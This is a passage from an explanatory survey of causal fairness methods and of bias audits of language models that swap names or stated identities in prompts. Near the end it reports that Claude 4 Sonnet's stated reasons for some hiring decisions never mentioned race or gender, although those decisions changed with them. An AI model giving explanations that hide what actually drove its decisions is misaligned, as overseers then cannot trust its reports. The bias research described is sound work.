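The total gap is −6.5. The direct effect in the formula is DE_{1,0} = 5.5 − 3.5 = 2, and subtracting it gives the −2 in the last row. In a linear model, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect, so the gap is also the sum SE_{0,1} + IE_{0,1} + DE_{0,1}.

The plain sum can fail when the effect of A depends on the mediators. Suppose that 70% of men and 50% of women apply to the sciences, as before, and that the arts admit 10% of all applicants, but the sciences now admit 80% of men and 60% of women. The overall rates are 59% for men and 35% for women, a gap of −24 points with men as the baseline. If women kept their departments but received men's admission rates, 45% would get in. The formula therefore attributes −14 points to the indirect effect and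 −10 to the direct one.

Zhang and Bareinboim give a second version of the formula, which starts from the other group:

gap = DE_{0,1}(y | 0) − SE_{1,0}(y) − IE_{1,0}(y | 0).

This version uses men who keep their departments but are admitted at women's rates, and 45% of them would also get in. It attributes −14 points to the direct effect and −10 to the indirect effect, for a total of −24. Measuring both effects from 0 to 1 and adding them would give −28, which is too large.

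Both versions are correct, but they apply to different practical questions. If the sciences raised women's admission rate to 80%, a gap of 14 points would remain, compared with 10 points if they lowered men's rate to 60%. A claim that direct discrimination accounts for 42% or 58% of a gap is incomplete without the version of the formula used to calculate it.

The word "spurious" means only that A is not the cause. Zhang and Bareinboim imagine a company that hires only on education, in a society where education makes people less religious. Religious applicants are hired less often, and the entire gap is spurious. Some people would accept that gap, but fewer would accept redlining, in which a bank turns down applicants from certain areas and race is associated with area. Counterfactual fairness does not address spurious effects, since any predictor built only from variables that A does not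 affect satisfies it.

### Resolving variables and proxies

A graph with many variables has many routes from A to the output, and Kilbertus and colleagues consider it tedious to judge every one, so they label variables instead. A *resolving variable* is one that A influences in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. For example, department is a resolving variable for people who accept the route through it. A predictor exhibits *unresolved discrimination* if a directed path from A reaches it without passing through a resolving variable.

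Under this sceptical approach, every path counts as discriminatory unless a resolving variable justifies it. If the analyst labels nothing as resolving, A is not allowed to influence the predictor at all. The criterion is then a causal analogue of demographic parity, though the groups may still have different predictions because of spurious effects.

Kilbertus and colleagues also describe a more benevolent approach, which allows every path except those that pass through a *proxy*. A proxy is a descendant of A, such as a name or the language spoken at home, that the analyst does not want to affect the prediction. A predictor is free of *proxy discrimination* if setting the proxy P to a different value leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged:

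P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′.

Removing unresolved discrimination can require access to the protected attribute. Suppose that an employer scores candidates on a qualification E and an interview rating X:

E = α_E A + N_E,  X = α_X A + βE + N_X,  Ŷ = λ_E E + λ_X X.

N_E and N_X are background variables. The employer accepts that the groups differ in qualifications, so E is a resolving variable. But the interviewers mark down members of group 1 for no good reason, which makes α_X negative.

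To isolate this forbidden influence, Kilbertus and colleagues replace E with a random draw η from its overall distribution. This cuts the arrow from A to E. Substituting the equation for X into the one for Ŷ gives

Ŷ = (λ_E + λ_X β)η + λ_X α_X A + λ_X N_X.

The distribution of Ŷ must not depend on A, and A appears only in the middle term, so the employer needs λ_X α_X = 0. Since α_X is not zero, λ_X must be zero, which means the employer must ignore the interview. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that ignoring it also blocks an accepted route, from A through E and X to Ŷ. The employer can compensate for losing that route by giving E a different weight, but cannot recover N_X, the part of the rating that reflects neither group nor qualification and may be the reason for holding interviews.

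If the predictor can use A, the employer adds a term λ_A A and sets λ_A = −λ_X α_X. The result is

Ŷ = λ_E E + λ_X(X − α_X A).

If interviewers subtract two points from the score of every member of group 1, this predictor adds them back and keeps everything else the interview revealed. A rule against using the protected attribute would prevent that correction.

A predictor without access to A can sometimes cancel the bias by combining features. If interviewers deduct two points from one rating and one point from another because of A, subtracting twice the second rating from the first removes the effect. But the resulting combination may not predict anything useful, and Kilbertus and colleagues know of no principled way to construct one in general.

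Proxies are easier to handle because they are usually available to the predictor. If we replace E with a proxy P, the same derivation gives a predictor based on X − βP, which removes the proxy's influence and keeps the rest of A's influence. Estimating β still takes care because A is a common cause of P and X. The coefficient from regressing X on P alone would therefore include some of A's own influence. Dropping P from the inputs is enough only if P does not affect any of the remaining features.

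### Changing the attribute along chosen arrows

A variable may lie on both an acceptable and an unacceptable route, so labels on variables cannot express every judgement. *Path-specific counterfactual fairness* applies to routes instead. Nabi and Shpitser, Chiappa, and Wu and colleagues developed versions of it in 2018 and 2019. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) summarises their common requirement, which is that the protected attribute A must have no effect along any forbidden route. For an individual, this means that the prediction must have the same distribution as it would if A had been different along the forbidden routes only.

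The calculation begins with abduction, as before, and then differs in how it passes on the changed value:

1. For every arrow that leaves A, send the new value a′ if the arrow is on a forbidden route, and the actual value a if it is not.
2. Go through the graph from causes to effects and recompute each variable with the person's own background variables.
3. If a variable lies on both forbidden and permitted routes, keep two versions of it. Send the changed version along the forbidden route and the original version everywhere else.
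4. Compare the resulting prediction with the actual one.

In the department model, the woman who applied to the arts and was rejected would have had a 31% chance of admission as a man when the change affected everything downstream. If only the direct arrow is forbidden, she keeps her department and her interview, and since this model ignores her sex, she is certain to be rejected again. In the direct model with a base rate of 0.45, she was rejected because U_Y was at least 0.45. As a man, she would have been admitted if U_Y was below 0.59, which has probability 0.14/0.55, or about 25%, given her rejection. The path-specific criterion therefore passes the university that ignores sex and fails the one that uses it, even though both have the same overall admission rates.

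The third step is harder to picture. Suppose that A affects where people live, W, and that this affects how convenient their commute is, V. An employer may take the commute into account but not the neighbourhood itself. The equations are

W = −A + U,  V = W,  Ŷ = 3W + V.

A member of group 1 with U = 2 has W = 1 and V = 1, so her score is 4. If she had been in group 0 in every respect, W and V would both have been 2 and her score would have been 8. In the path-specific counterfactual, the score uses the changed neighbourhood, W = 2, but the commute still depends on her actual neighbourhood, so V = 1. Her score is then 7, and the three-point difference from her actual score is the forbidden part of the effect.

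An effect that requires a variable, such as a person's neighbourhood, to have two values at once is generally not identifiable, even if the graph is correct and there are no hidden confounders. The equations give an exact answer in this example, but without them an analyst can at best calculate bounds.

### The standard fairness model and business necessity

Plečko and Bareinboim avoid this problem with a template graph, the *standard fairness model*, which only requires the analyst to sort the variables into the protected attribute A, the confounders Z, the mediators W and the outcome. Arrows run from A and Z to W and the outcome, and from W to the outcome. A double-headed arrow between A and Z allows for an association between them without specifying its source.

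Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the arrows within Z and within W make no difference to the direct, indirect and spurious effects, as long as there is no hidden confounding between the groups of variables.

Under the same assumption, Zhang and Bareinboim show that all three effects are identifiable from ordinary data. The direct effect, for example, is

DE_{0,1}(y | a) = Σ_{z,w} [P(y | A = 1, w, z) − P(y | A = 0, w, z)] P(w | A = 0, z) P(z | A = a).

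The analyst compares the groups among people with the same mediators and confounders, then averages the differences using group 0's distribution of mediators. The right-hand side contains no counterfactuals, so she needs to know much less than for counterfactual fairness, which usually requires the equations as well as the graph. However, she cannot use the template to treat mediators within W differently. If W contains both department and test score, she cannot allow the effect through one and forbid the effect through the other.

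The analyst then chooses which effects to allow. Plečko and Bareinboim base this choice on two doctrines of American discrimination law. They associate the direct effect with *disparate treatment*, in which a decision depends on the protected attribute itself, and the indirect and spurious effects with *disparate impact*, in which a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group. An employer may defend such a practice as a *business necessity* if it is relevant to the job.

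In their 2023 paper, Plečko and Bareinboim turn this defence into a *business necessity set*, a list of the effects that a predictor may reproduce. Effects outside the set must be zero for the prediction Ŷ, and effects inside it must be the same size for Ŷ as for the recorded outcome Y. Earlier path-specific criteria placed no limit on the size of permitted effects, so a predictor could exaggerate them.

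The rule leads to demographic parity if the business necessity set is empty, and to *predictive parity* if the set contains every effect. Under predictive parity, people with the same prediction have the same outcomes on average, whatever their group. The two criteria are incompatible except in degenerate cases, and sets between these extremes give a range of compromises.

The requirement to match Y makes sense only if Y is trustworthy, which an arrest record may not be.

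Plečko and Bareinboim apply the method to COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending within two years. They compare non-white and white defendants, treating age and sex as confounders and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge as mediators. They suppose that a court permits the spurious effect but forbids the direct and indirect effects.

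The table gives each effect's contribution to the gap in percentage points. Positive numbers mean a higher rate for non-white defendants. (The paper reports the indirect and spurious effects with the opposite sign and subtracts them.) The last column is for a new predictor that Plečko and Bareinboim trained after removing the forbidden effects.

| Contribution to the gap | Recorded reoffending | Northpointe's predictions | Adjusted predictor |
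|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.08 | 6.00 | −0.72 |
| Indirect | 5.06 | 7.73 | 0.25 |
| Spurious | 3.17 | 3.75 | 2.75 |
| Sum | 8.15 | 17.48 | 2.28 |

The gap in Northpointe's predictions is about twice the gap in recorded reoffending. Most of the excess comes from the direct effect, which is 6 points for the predictions (95% confidence interval about 3 to 9) and almost zero for recorded reoffending. The adjusted predictor would satisfy the imagined court because it has no statistically significant direct or indirect effect, and its spurious effect is close to the one for recorded reoffending.

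Plečko and Bareinboim go too far in concluding that Northpointe's predictions clearly violate the doctrine of disparate treatment, because a direct effect includes every route that does not pass through the listed mediators. ProPublica, the news organisation that published the data in 2016, reported that the COMPAS questionnaire does not ask about race. The 6 points probably come through answers that the questionnaire collects but the dataset lacks, such as those about employment or family. If these answers were included as mediators, some or all of the direct effect would become indirect. The total would still be a concern, but the legal argument would be different.

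### Who decides which routes are acceptable

People have to choose which effects belong in the business necessity set, because no calculation can settle it. Plečko and Bareinboim say that social consensus and legal requirements usually determine the choice, and they describe their own choice for COMPAS as arbitrary. They leave engineers to measure the effects, and lawyers, policymakers and social scientists to interpret what the measurements mean for society. Kilbertus and colleagues likewise treat "resolving" and "proxy" as labels that people choose for a variable.

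These choices can be contentious even in the standard example. Much of the literature on Berkeley assumes that only the direct route is unfair, on the grounds that applicants choose their own departments. But a university decides how many places each department has, and if it gives fewer to the subjects that women prefer, the route through department reflects the university's decisions as well as the applicants'.

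A direct effect also need not always be zero. A university may want to give some preference to a disadvantaged group to make up for the other effects. Zhang and Bareinboim propose that such a preference is "narrowly tailored", a term from American constitutional law, if it reduces the remaining gap without reversing it. In the linear example, the indirect and spurious effects leave group 1 behind by 4.5 points, so the preference could be up to 4.5 points. This quantifies one part of the legal idea, but it does not establish that the preference is justified.

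## What it means to change a person's race or sex in a model

The methods described so far all set the protected attribute A to another value. An auditor can easily replace "local" with "immigrant" in Bob's tax record and run the trained classifier again. But the calculation also lowered Bob's income from 0.9 to 0.7, an estimate of what his income would have been had he been an immigrant. Critics from philosophy and law argue that when A is race or sex, nothing coherent in the world corresponds to this kind of estimate.

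### The argument against race and sex as causes

The argument runs as follows:

1. A claim that A causes an outcome needs a well-defined change in A that leaves the same person to compare.
2. Race and sex consist partly of the social facts that causal graphs present as their effects.
3. So no change of race or sex alone leaves the same person to compare, and the causal claim has no clear meaning.

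The requirement of a well-defined change comes from the statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland, whose slogan was "no causation without manipulation". Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, adds that the change must not alter the past. She asks how many people would have ridden the Washington Metro on 20 January 2017 if Hillary Clinton had become president that day instead of Donald Trump. Changing the president that morning would also require changing the campaign and the vote. Race raises the same difficulty. A white version of the comedian Eddie Murphy at 23 would have grown up differently, and his education, speech and humour might all be different.

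Kohler-Hausmann accepts that a model can define a change of race that nobody could carry out. Her objection is about what race is. She holds the constructivist view that social practices such as slavery, immigration law and segregation, not biology, create racial categories. An analyst who removes those social practices to isolate "race alone" is left with only a sign of race, such as skin colour. She compares this to asking how being Germany instead of Uruguay affects a country, after setting aside its history, institutions and language.

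Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply this reasoning to causal graphs. They distinguish causing something from *constituting* it, or being part of what it is. A thrown rock causes a window to break, but August is part of summer in the northern hemisphere, not a cause of it. Sunday Mass and the authority of the Pope are part of what Catholicism is, so it is unclear what "the effect of being Catholic" would mean if both were held constant.

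They say the same about sex in the Berkeley graph. In their view, the fact that more men than women apply to study mathematics is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society. The graph has a separate arrow from sex to department, which relies on *modularity*, the assumption that each equation could change while the others stayed the same. Under this assumption, if men and women chose the same departments, sex would keep its present meaning and effect on admissions committees. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann see no reason to expect that.

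They use an example about earlobes to explain why this matters for discrimination. Someone who rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them acts irrationally and perhaps unkindly. Rejecting women is a different kind of wrong, because sex already affects how people are treated in many other parts of life. So the direct effect is discriminatory because of the very facts that an analyst sets aside as "indirect effects".

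Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by elimination. Sceptics about race deny that races exist, which leaves nothing to change. On a constructivist view, race is tied to history and power, so it cannot change in isolation. Only if race is biological could it change while the person stayed the same, and Kasirzadeh and Smart reject that view as scientifically outdated.

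The argument damages some methods more than others. In counterfactual fairness, Kusner and colleagues hold fixed only what A does not affect, which is why Bob's income changes with his nationality. Their version of a white Eddie Murphy would have a different education as well as a different race. Kasirzadeh and Smart are therefore wrong to write that the method keeps everything else about the person the same. A predictor built from non-descendants of sex also excludes department, whether department is an effect of sex or part of what sex is. The counterfactual calculation does require some facts about the person, the background variables U, that could be the same in both lives.

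The argument is stronger against path-specific methods. To measure a direct effect, an analyst changes sex while holding the choice of department fixed, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject that separation. If a trained model takes sex as an input, an analyst can still calculate how its output changes when only that input changes, because the calculation depends on the model's mathematical function and not on what sex is. The dispute is over whether the result measures discrimination.

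The number of people the change involves also matters. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individuals can depart from the pattern, as a Catholic who skips Mass does. Imagining one woman as a man need not alter what mathematics means to everybody else. Their objection applies more clearly to asking how committees would treat women if equal numbers of men and women applied to mathematics, because a society where that happened would be a different one.

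### Treating the change as shorthand

Kusner and colleagues agree that "race" and "sex" compress complex events into single variables, but they consider it counterproductive to deny that either can be a cause. They treat an intervention on race or sex as shorthand for a set of narrower interventions, each of which might be possible even if nobody could carry them all out together. Kohler-Hausmann discusses a similar proposal by Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, who describe race as a "bundle of sticks" that includes things a researcher can vary, such as a person's name, dialect or neighbourhood.

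This gives a clear meaning to claims about the components, but a classifier can pass a test of each component and still fail when all of them change together. Suppose being a local adds 0.1 to income by giving access to certain jobs and another 0.1 because employers prefer locals. Bob's income would be 0.8 if either component changed alone and 0.7 if both changed. A classifier that ignores nationality and flags incomes below 0.75 would pass both individual tests and fail the combined one. The result therefore depends on which components the analyst includes in "nationality", and a single variable coded 0 or 1 does not record that choice.

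Kasirzadeh and Smart want developers to make such choices explicit. Their checklist covers which conception of race a model uses, whom the developers consulted about it, and what they lose by turning race into a variable.

Silva answers the critics in a footnote, calling their argument an old "zombie". In his summary, they argue that because race has many components, and an intervention on all of them is not obviously possible, no meaningful aspect of race can be a cause. He is right that this conclusion does not follow. He recommends a paper on obesity as a better discussion of composite variables. The comparison is helpful because people can lose weight through exercise or illness, which affect health differently, and researchers can study each separately.

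But Silva's summary leaves out Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main point. They object that some variables drawn as effects of race or sex are actually parts of it, which is different from objecting that race or sex has many parts. Silva's reply also defends causal claims about aspects of race, whereas counterfactual fairness requires changing A as a whole.

### Changing what a decision-maker perceives

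A different reply, from the statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin, is to change a decision-maker's perception of race instead of anyone's actual race. An experimenter can do this by changing the name on a job application. The experimenter then compares two responses by the same employer and treats everything that happened to the applicant beforehand as fixed. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, note that this sometimes resolves the difficulty of defining a change of race. Social scientists have long run audit studies of this kind, which *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes as a widely accepted gold standard for detecting discrimination. Developers run similar swaps on trained models.

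The approach also helps an analyst decide what to hold fixed. Kohler-Hausmann describes a lawsuit over policing in Alamance County, North Carolina, in which an expert used 20,059 traffic-stop forms to estimate how being Latino affected warnings, citations and arrests. The judge objected that the expert had not accounted for factors such as drivers' behaviour towards the officer. But the officer's treatment of a driver may affect how the driver behaves. If the officer's perception of the driver influenced that treatment, holding the driver's behaviour fixed would hide part of the effect.

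A test that changes only perceived race leaves out all the effects race had before the encounter. Nilforoshan and colleagues draw a graph in which race affects educational opportunities, which affect test scores. Suppose that worse schooling lowers one group's scores by 50 points, and that a college admits everyone above a cut-off without considering race. Changing the race the college perceives would not affect any decision. Yet an applicant from that group who missed the cut-off by 30 points would have got in with the other group's schooling. Unlike the perception test, counterfactual fairness counts those 50 points. The perception test would also miss the effect of segregated housing if a lender used applicants' addresses.

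Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that their approach depends on being willing to excuse the decision-maker for earlier events. This may be reasonable when a court is judging one employer's conduct. The approach is less helpful to a developer deciding whether to use test scores, because the unequal schooling behind those scores is the reason for concern.

Requiring a comparison between otherwise identical people can also make discrimination very hard to prove. Kohler-Hausmann, who submitted an expert report in the case, describes a challenge to drug-robbery stings in New York. None of the 95 defendants in 18 such cases was white. The judge still refused to order the government to hand over records of how agents chose their targets, partly because the defendants could not identify a comparable white person whom the agents had not targeted. Comparable people are hardest to find where segregation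 has made the groups' lives most different.

Even the perception of race may be hard to isolate. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) considers a prosecutor deciding whether to charge someone. A researcher compares decisions on the same case when the prosecutor perceives the person as Black and as white, holding criminal record and economic status fixed. But perceiving someone as Black may include forming beliefs about their criminal record or economic status. If so, holding these fixed removes part of the effect the researcher set out to measure.

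There may be a good reason to remove it, for instance that prosecutors may legitimately consider a criminal record. But that reason is a view about fair treatment, which causal analysis cannot supply. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to say what they think perceiving race includes and which differences justify different treatment. They do not reject experiments, and they accept that what perceiving race includes can be tested empirically. The difficulty is smaller for a model that receives race as a single entry, since a swap changes only that entry. It is greater when the input is a name or a photograph, which can carry other information.

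### Keeping the attribute fixed

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) avoid the disputed step of changing a person's race or sex. They instead ask what different starting conditions would have led to a different outcome for that person.

They use a *backtracking counterfactual*, which keeps every equation in the model and changes the background variables instead. An intervention on A does the reverse. Since backtracking replaces no equation, it does not need modularity. In its simplest form, the method works like this:

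1. Divide the background variables into those the person could change and those she could not. Redraw the former from their distribution in the population, and keep the latter at their actual values.
2. Put the new values through the original equations, and keep only the draws that produce the outcome of interest, such as a job offer.
3. In those draws, examine the *opportunity set* S, a list of changeable variables that the analyst believes represent opportunity.
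4. Compare the result with the distribution of S among everyone who gets that outcome.

A predictor satisfies *individual equality of counterfactual opportunity* for a person if the two distributions match for every outcome y*:

P(S* | Ŷ* = y*, Ŷ = y, X = x, A = a) = P(S* | Ŷ* = y*).

The asterisks mark counterfactual values, and the rest is the person's actual record.

Bynum and colleagues illustrate this with an employer who hires every majority applicant but hires minority applicants only if their qualification score is above 0. The groups are equal in size, and half of each scores above 0. If we redraw a minority applicant's score and keep the draws that lead to an offer, all of them are above 0, compared with half for a majority applicant. Among all hires, two-thirds have scores above 0, so the employer fails the test. The test doesn't require changing anyone's group. A related measure,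 *effort*, is the distance between a person's actual opportunities and those that would produce a different outcome.

Bynum and colleagues found that the criterion can disagree with counterfactual fairness. Using a sample of 5,000 students from the law-school data, they compared random guesses with versions of the full, unaware and Fair Add predictors, of which only Fair Add is designed to be counterfactually fair.

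Whether the counterfactually fair model passes depends on the opportunity set. If the set contains only the error terms for LSAT and GPA, the model should pass, because it uses only those errors and they have the same distribution in both racial groups. When Bynum and colleagues added the LSAT score itself, all four predictors failed. Even random guesses cannot pass, because the students who randomly receive a favourable prediction still have different LSAT scores in the two groups.

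Random guesses would satisfy counterfactual fairness, but the new criterion can reveal an inequality that no change to the predictor would remove. Bynum and colleagues conclude that the process that produced the unequal scores would then have to change. They found the same pattern in simulated hiring data, where circumstances related to age affected one of two qualifications. No predictor met the criterion while the opportunity set included that qualification, but some could once it was left out.

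Deciding whether the LSAT belongs in the set is a moral judgement, much like deciding whether a university may take department into account. The analyst still needs structural equations, although a link between race and LSAT scores can now represent an association instead of a causal effect. The method can show that minority applicants need better qualifications for the same job, but it cannot answer the question Bob might ask, which is whether a particular applicant would have been hired if she had belonged to the majority.

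## Testing a trained model with counterfactual inputs

An auditor can test a finished model without knowing how its developer trained it. She runs a person's record through the model, runs it again with the protected attribute changed, and compares the two outputs. The comparison of Bob as a local and as an immigrant was one such test, and an audit repeats it for many people. The hard part is deciding what else in the record should change with the attribute.

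### Counting changed decisions

For tabular data, an audit of counterfactual fairness has four steps:

1. Draw a causal graph of the features and fit an equation for each feature, which gives a structural causal model.
2. For each person in a test set, use abduction, action and prediction to generate the counterfactual version of their record.
3. Run the original and counterfactual records through the trained model.
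4. Count the people whose predicted class changes. Their share of the test set is the *switch rate*.

Valério and colleagues use two more specific rates. The *positive switch rate* (PSR) is the share of people originally predicted 0 whose counterfactual prediction is 1. The *negative switch rate* (NSR) is the share of people originally predicted 1 whose counterfactual prediction is 0:

PSR = (number who switch from 0 to 1) / (number originally predicted 0)

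NSR = (number who switch from 1 to 0) / (number originally predicted 1).

"Positive" refers to class 1, which can be bad news for the person. In the tax example, class 1 means that the authority flags someone for possible fraud. Suppose that the classifier ignores nationality and flags every income below 0.75. Under the income equation used for Bob, I = 0.5 + 0.2N + U, a local would have earned 0.2 less as an immigrant, and an immigrant would have earned 0.2 more as a local. Here are the results for Bob and nine other people:

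| Person | Nationality | Income | Counterfactual income | Flagged | Flagged in counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Local | 0.90 | 0.70 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Local | 0.98 | 0.78 | No | No |
| 3 | Local | 0.85 | 0.65 | No | Yes |
| 4 | Local | 0.80 | 0.60 | No | Yes |
| 5 | Local | 0.60 | 0.40 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Immigrant | 0.80 | 1.00 | No | No |
| 7 | Immigrant | 0.70 | 0.90 | Yes | No |
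| 8 | Immigrant | 0.60 | 0.80 | Yes | No |
| 9 | Immigrant | 0.50 | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | Immigrant | 0.40 | 0.60 | Yes | Yes |

Five of the ten predictions change, so the switch rate is 50%. The classifier originally cleared five people and would have flagged three of them, for a PSR of 60%. It originally flagged five people and would have cleared two of them, for an NSR of 40%.

The results by group show that the classifier puts immigrants at a disadvantage. Three of the four locals it cleared would have been flagged if they had been immigrants, and two of the four immigrants it flagged would have been cleared if they had been locals. No one would have been flagged as a local but cleared as an immigrant.

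Switch rates count only the changes that cross the decision threshold. A fraud probability that rises from 0.1 to 0.4 does not change the predicted class if the threshold is 0.5, so a careful auditor also compares the scores.

### Why changing the attribute alone is not enough

Changing only the entry for nationality requires no causal graph, but in the example it gives a switch rate of zero. The classifier does not use nationality directly, and all of nationality's influence passes through income, which this test leaves unchanged.

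The difference can be large on real data. Valério and colleagues trained three classifiers to predict reoffending from the Florida court records behind the COMPAS debate, and left race out of the inputs. Changing the race entry could therefore not have altered a single prediction. They then generated full counterfactual versions of the defendants. Of the white defendants whom a classifier predicted would not reoffend, between 26.5% and 42.2%, depending on the classifier, would have received the opposite prediction had they been Black. Of the Black defendants whom it predicted would reoffend, between 28.2% and 39.1% would have received the opposite prediction had they been white. (These figures are averages over 352 causal graphs that fitted the data and some basic assumptions.)

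These rates are reliable only if the equations behind them are accurate. Valério and colleagues used linear equations, which shift every defendant's number of prior convictions by the same amount when race changes. This can produce a fractional or negative number of convictions. No real record contains such a number, so some of the switches may occur because the model behaves erratically on unfamiliar inputs.

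Changing only the attribute can also make a fair model look discriminatory. In the red-car example, the fair insurer's prediction was X − 2A, where X was a driver's preference for red cars. Changing only A from 0 to 1 lowers the prediction by two points. In a full counterfactual version of the driver, X would change too, and the −2A term would cancel that change, leaving the prediction the same as before.

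The shortcut measures the direct effect of the attribute on the output, with every other input held fixed. This is useful for testing whether a model treats otherwise identical records differently.

### Paired prompts for language models

A tester can test a language model for bias with two prompts that are identical except for a name, a pronoun or a stated identity. The method comes from experiments on human employers. In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

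Because the tester chooses which name appears on each résumé, nothing in an applicant's life can have influenced that choice. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the name without requiring a causal graph of the applicant's life. It answers a narrower question, however, because paired prompts, like experiments that alter an employer's perception of race, leave out the effects of race on the applicant's schooling and work history.

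Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used counterfactual inputs to test 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model acted as a hiring manager and decided whether to invite a candidate to a telephone interview. The test used 24,024 pairs of candidates per model, and the candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender but different names.

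The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, invited only the candidate with the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the candidate with the Black-sounding name in 443, a gap of (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white-sounding names, and nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points (Llama 3.1 8B). Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods reversed the bias. That is plausible, but they studied only one model from 2023 and did not test the training methods.

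The gap also understates how many decisions changed, because most of the differences cancelled out. GPT-3.5 Turbo treated the two candidates differently in 5.8% of pairs and Llama 3.1 8B in 15.2%. Some of these differences probably reflect particular names rather than race.

### Telling bias from noise

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A tester needs to know how often this happens before interpreting a changed answer as bias. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, call this rate the *noise floor*. They measured it by repeating identical prompts with a different random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices.

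In part of their study, four models decided whether to recommend a strong opioid to patients whose race and sex the prompt stated. The table shows how often the decision changed:

| Model | Same patient, new seed | Different race or sex, new seed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.9% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 17.1% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.9% | 4.5% |

Without the first column, a tester might conclude that Gemma's recommendation depends on race or sex for almost one patient in five, when nearly all of those recommendations would have changed even if race and sex had stayed the same.

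Young and Matthews collected 58,080 responses from 17 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used six cases of their own and 50 that a clinician had written, and compared the responses for a white man with those for seven other combinations of race and sex. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of the 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference. On the clinician-written cases, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10. A less strict correction, applied within each model, left six significant differences, all favouring Black patients.

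The evidence on opioids is weaker. For the clinician-written cases, the data rule out differences of more than about 16 percentage points in how often a model offered an opioid, but they don't rule out a difference of 10 points, which would still matter to patients.

A test's design can also prevent it from detecting bias. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included each patient's own pain rating in the prompt. Two of the four models copied that number every time, so their ratings could not have differed by race. Young and Matthews removed the patient's rating before the main tests.

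### What a name carries with it

A test that uses only one name per group can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of the name. Young and Matthews used two white male names, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. Gemma rated other patients' pain 0.133 points higher on average than Greg Baker's, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If they had used only Greg Baker, the test would have suggested a small bias against white men.

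Testers often change several signals at once to make a résumé more realistic. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They kept the candidate's qualifications and past jobs the same but changed the name, title, pronouns and some descriptive wording, so a man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions.

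Keita and colleagues then used 300 résumés to separate the effect of gendered names, titles and pronouns from that of gendered wording. When the descriptive wording was identical, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role. Stereotypically male wording raised it in all four models in both roles. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

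Whether the rest of the gap counts as gender bias depends on which causal paths the tester considers acceptable. If referees tend to call women "empathetic" and equally qualified men "decisive", a model that rewards decisiveness reproduces their bias. But an employer may want to consider the difference if the words describe real differences between two candidates.

These results also show that the direction of the bias can depend on which output is measured. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested invited women to interview slightly more often than men, while all five models in this study estimated higher salaries for men.

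In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared different ways of signalling the same group. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary or legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. They signalled the user's race through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement. For each signal, they recorded how the answers differed from those to the same requests without it.

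Tonneau and colleagues found that the kind of signal used to indicate a user's race affected the answers more than the race it indicated. The effects of different signals for the same race had a correlation of only about 0.66, while the effects of the same kind of signal for Black and white users had a correlation of about 0.98. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals suggested a bias in favour of Black users and others a bias against them. A paired test with names therefore measures the effect of those names, and a tester needs further evidence to extend the result to race in general.

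### Sensitivity to wording and context

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that models that show little bias in a simple test can show more in a realistic one. When short prompts told the models not to discriminate, their hiring decisions showed little bias. When the prompts kept that instruction but added a company's name, location and description of its culture, gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. For Mistral Small 24B, one company's details raised the racial gap from 2 points to 11.

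Asking three commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations for 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and none mentioned either attribute.

The wording of the job advertisement can also affect bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language in an advertisement led some models to favour non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit led some to penalise such candidates.

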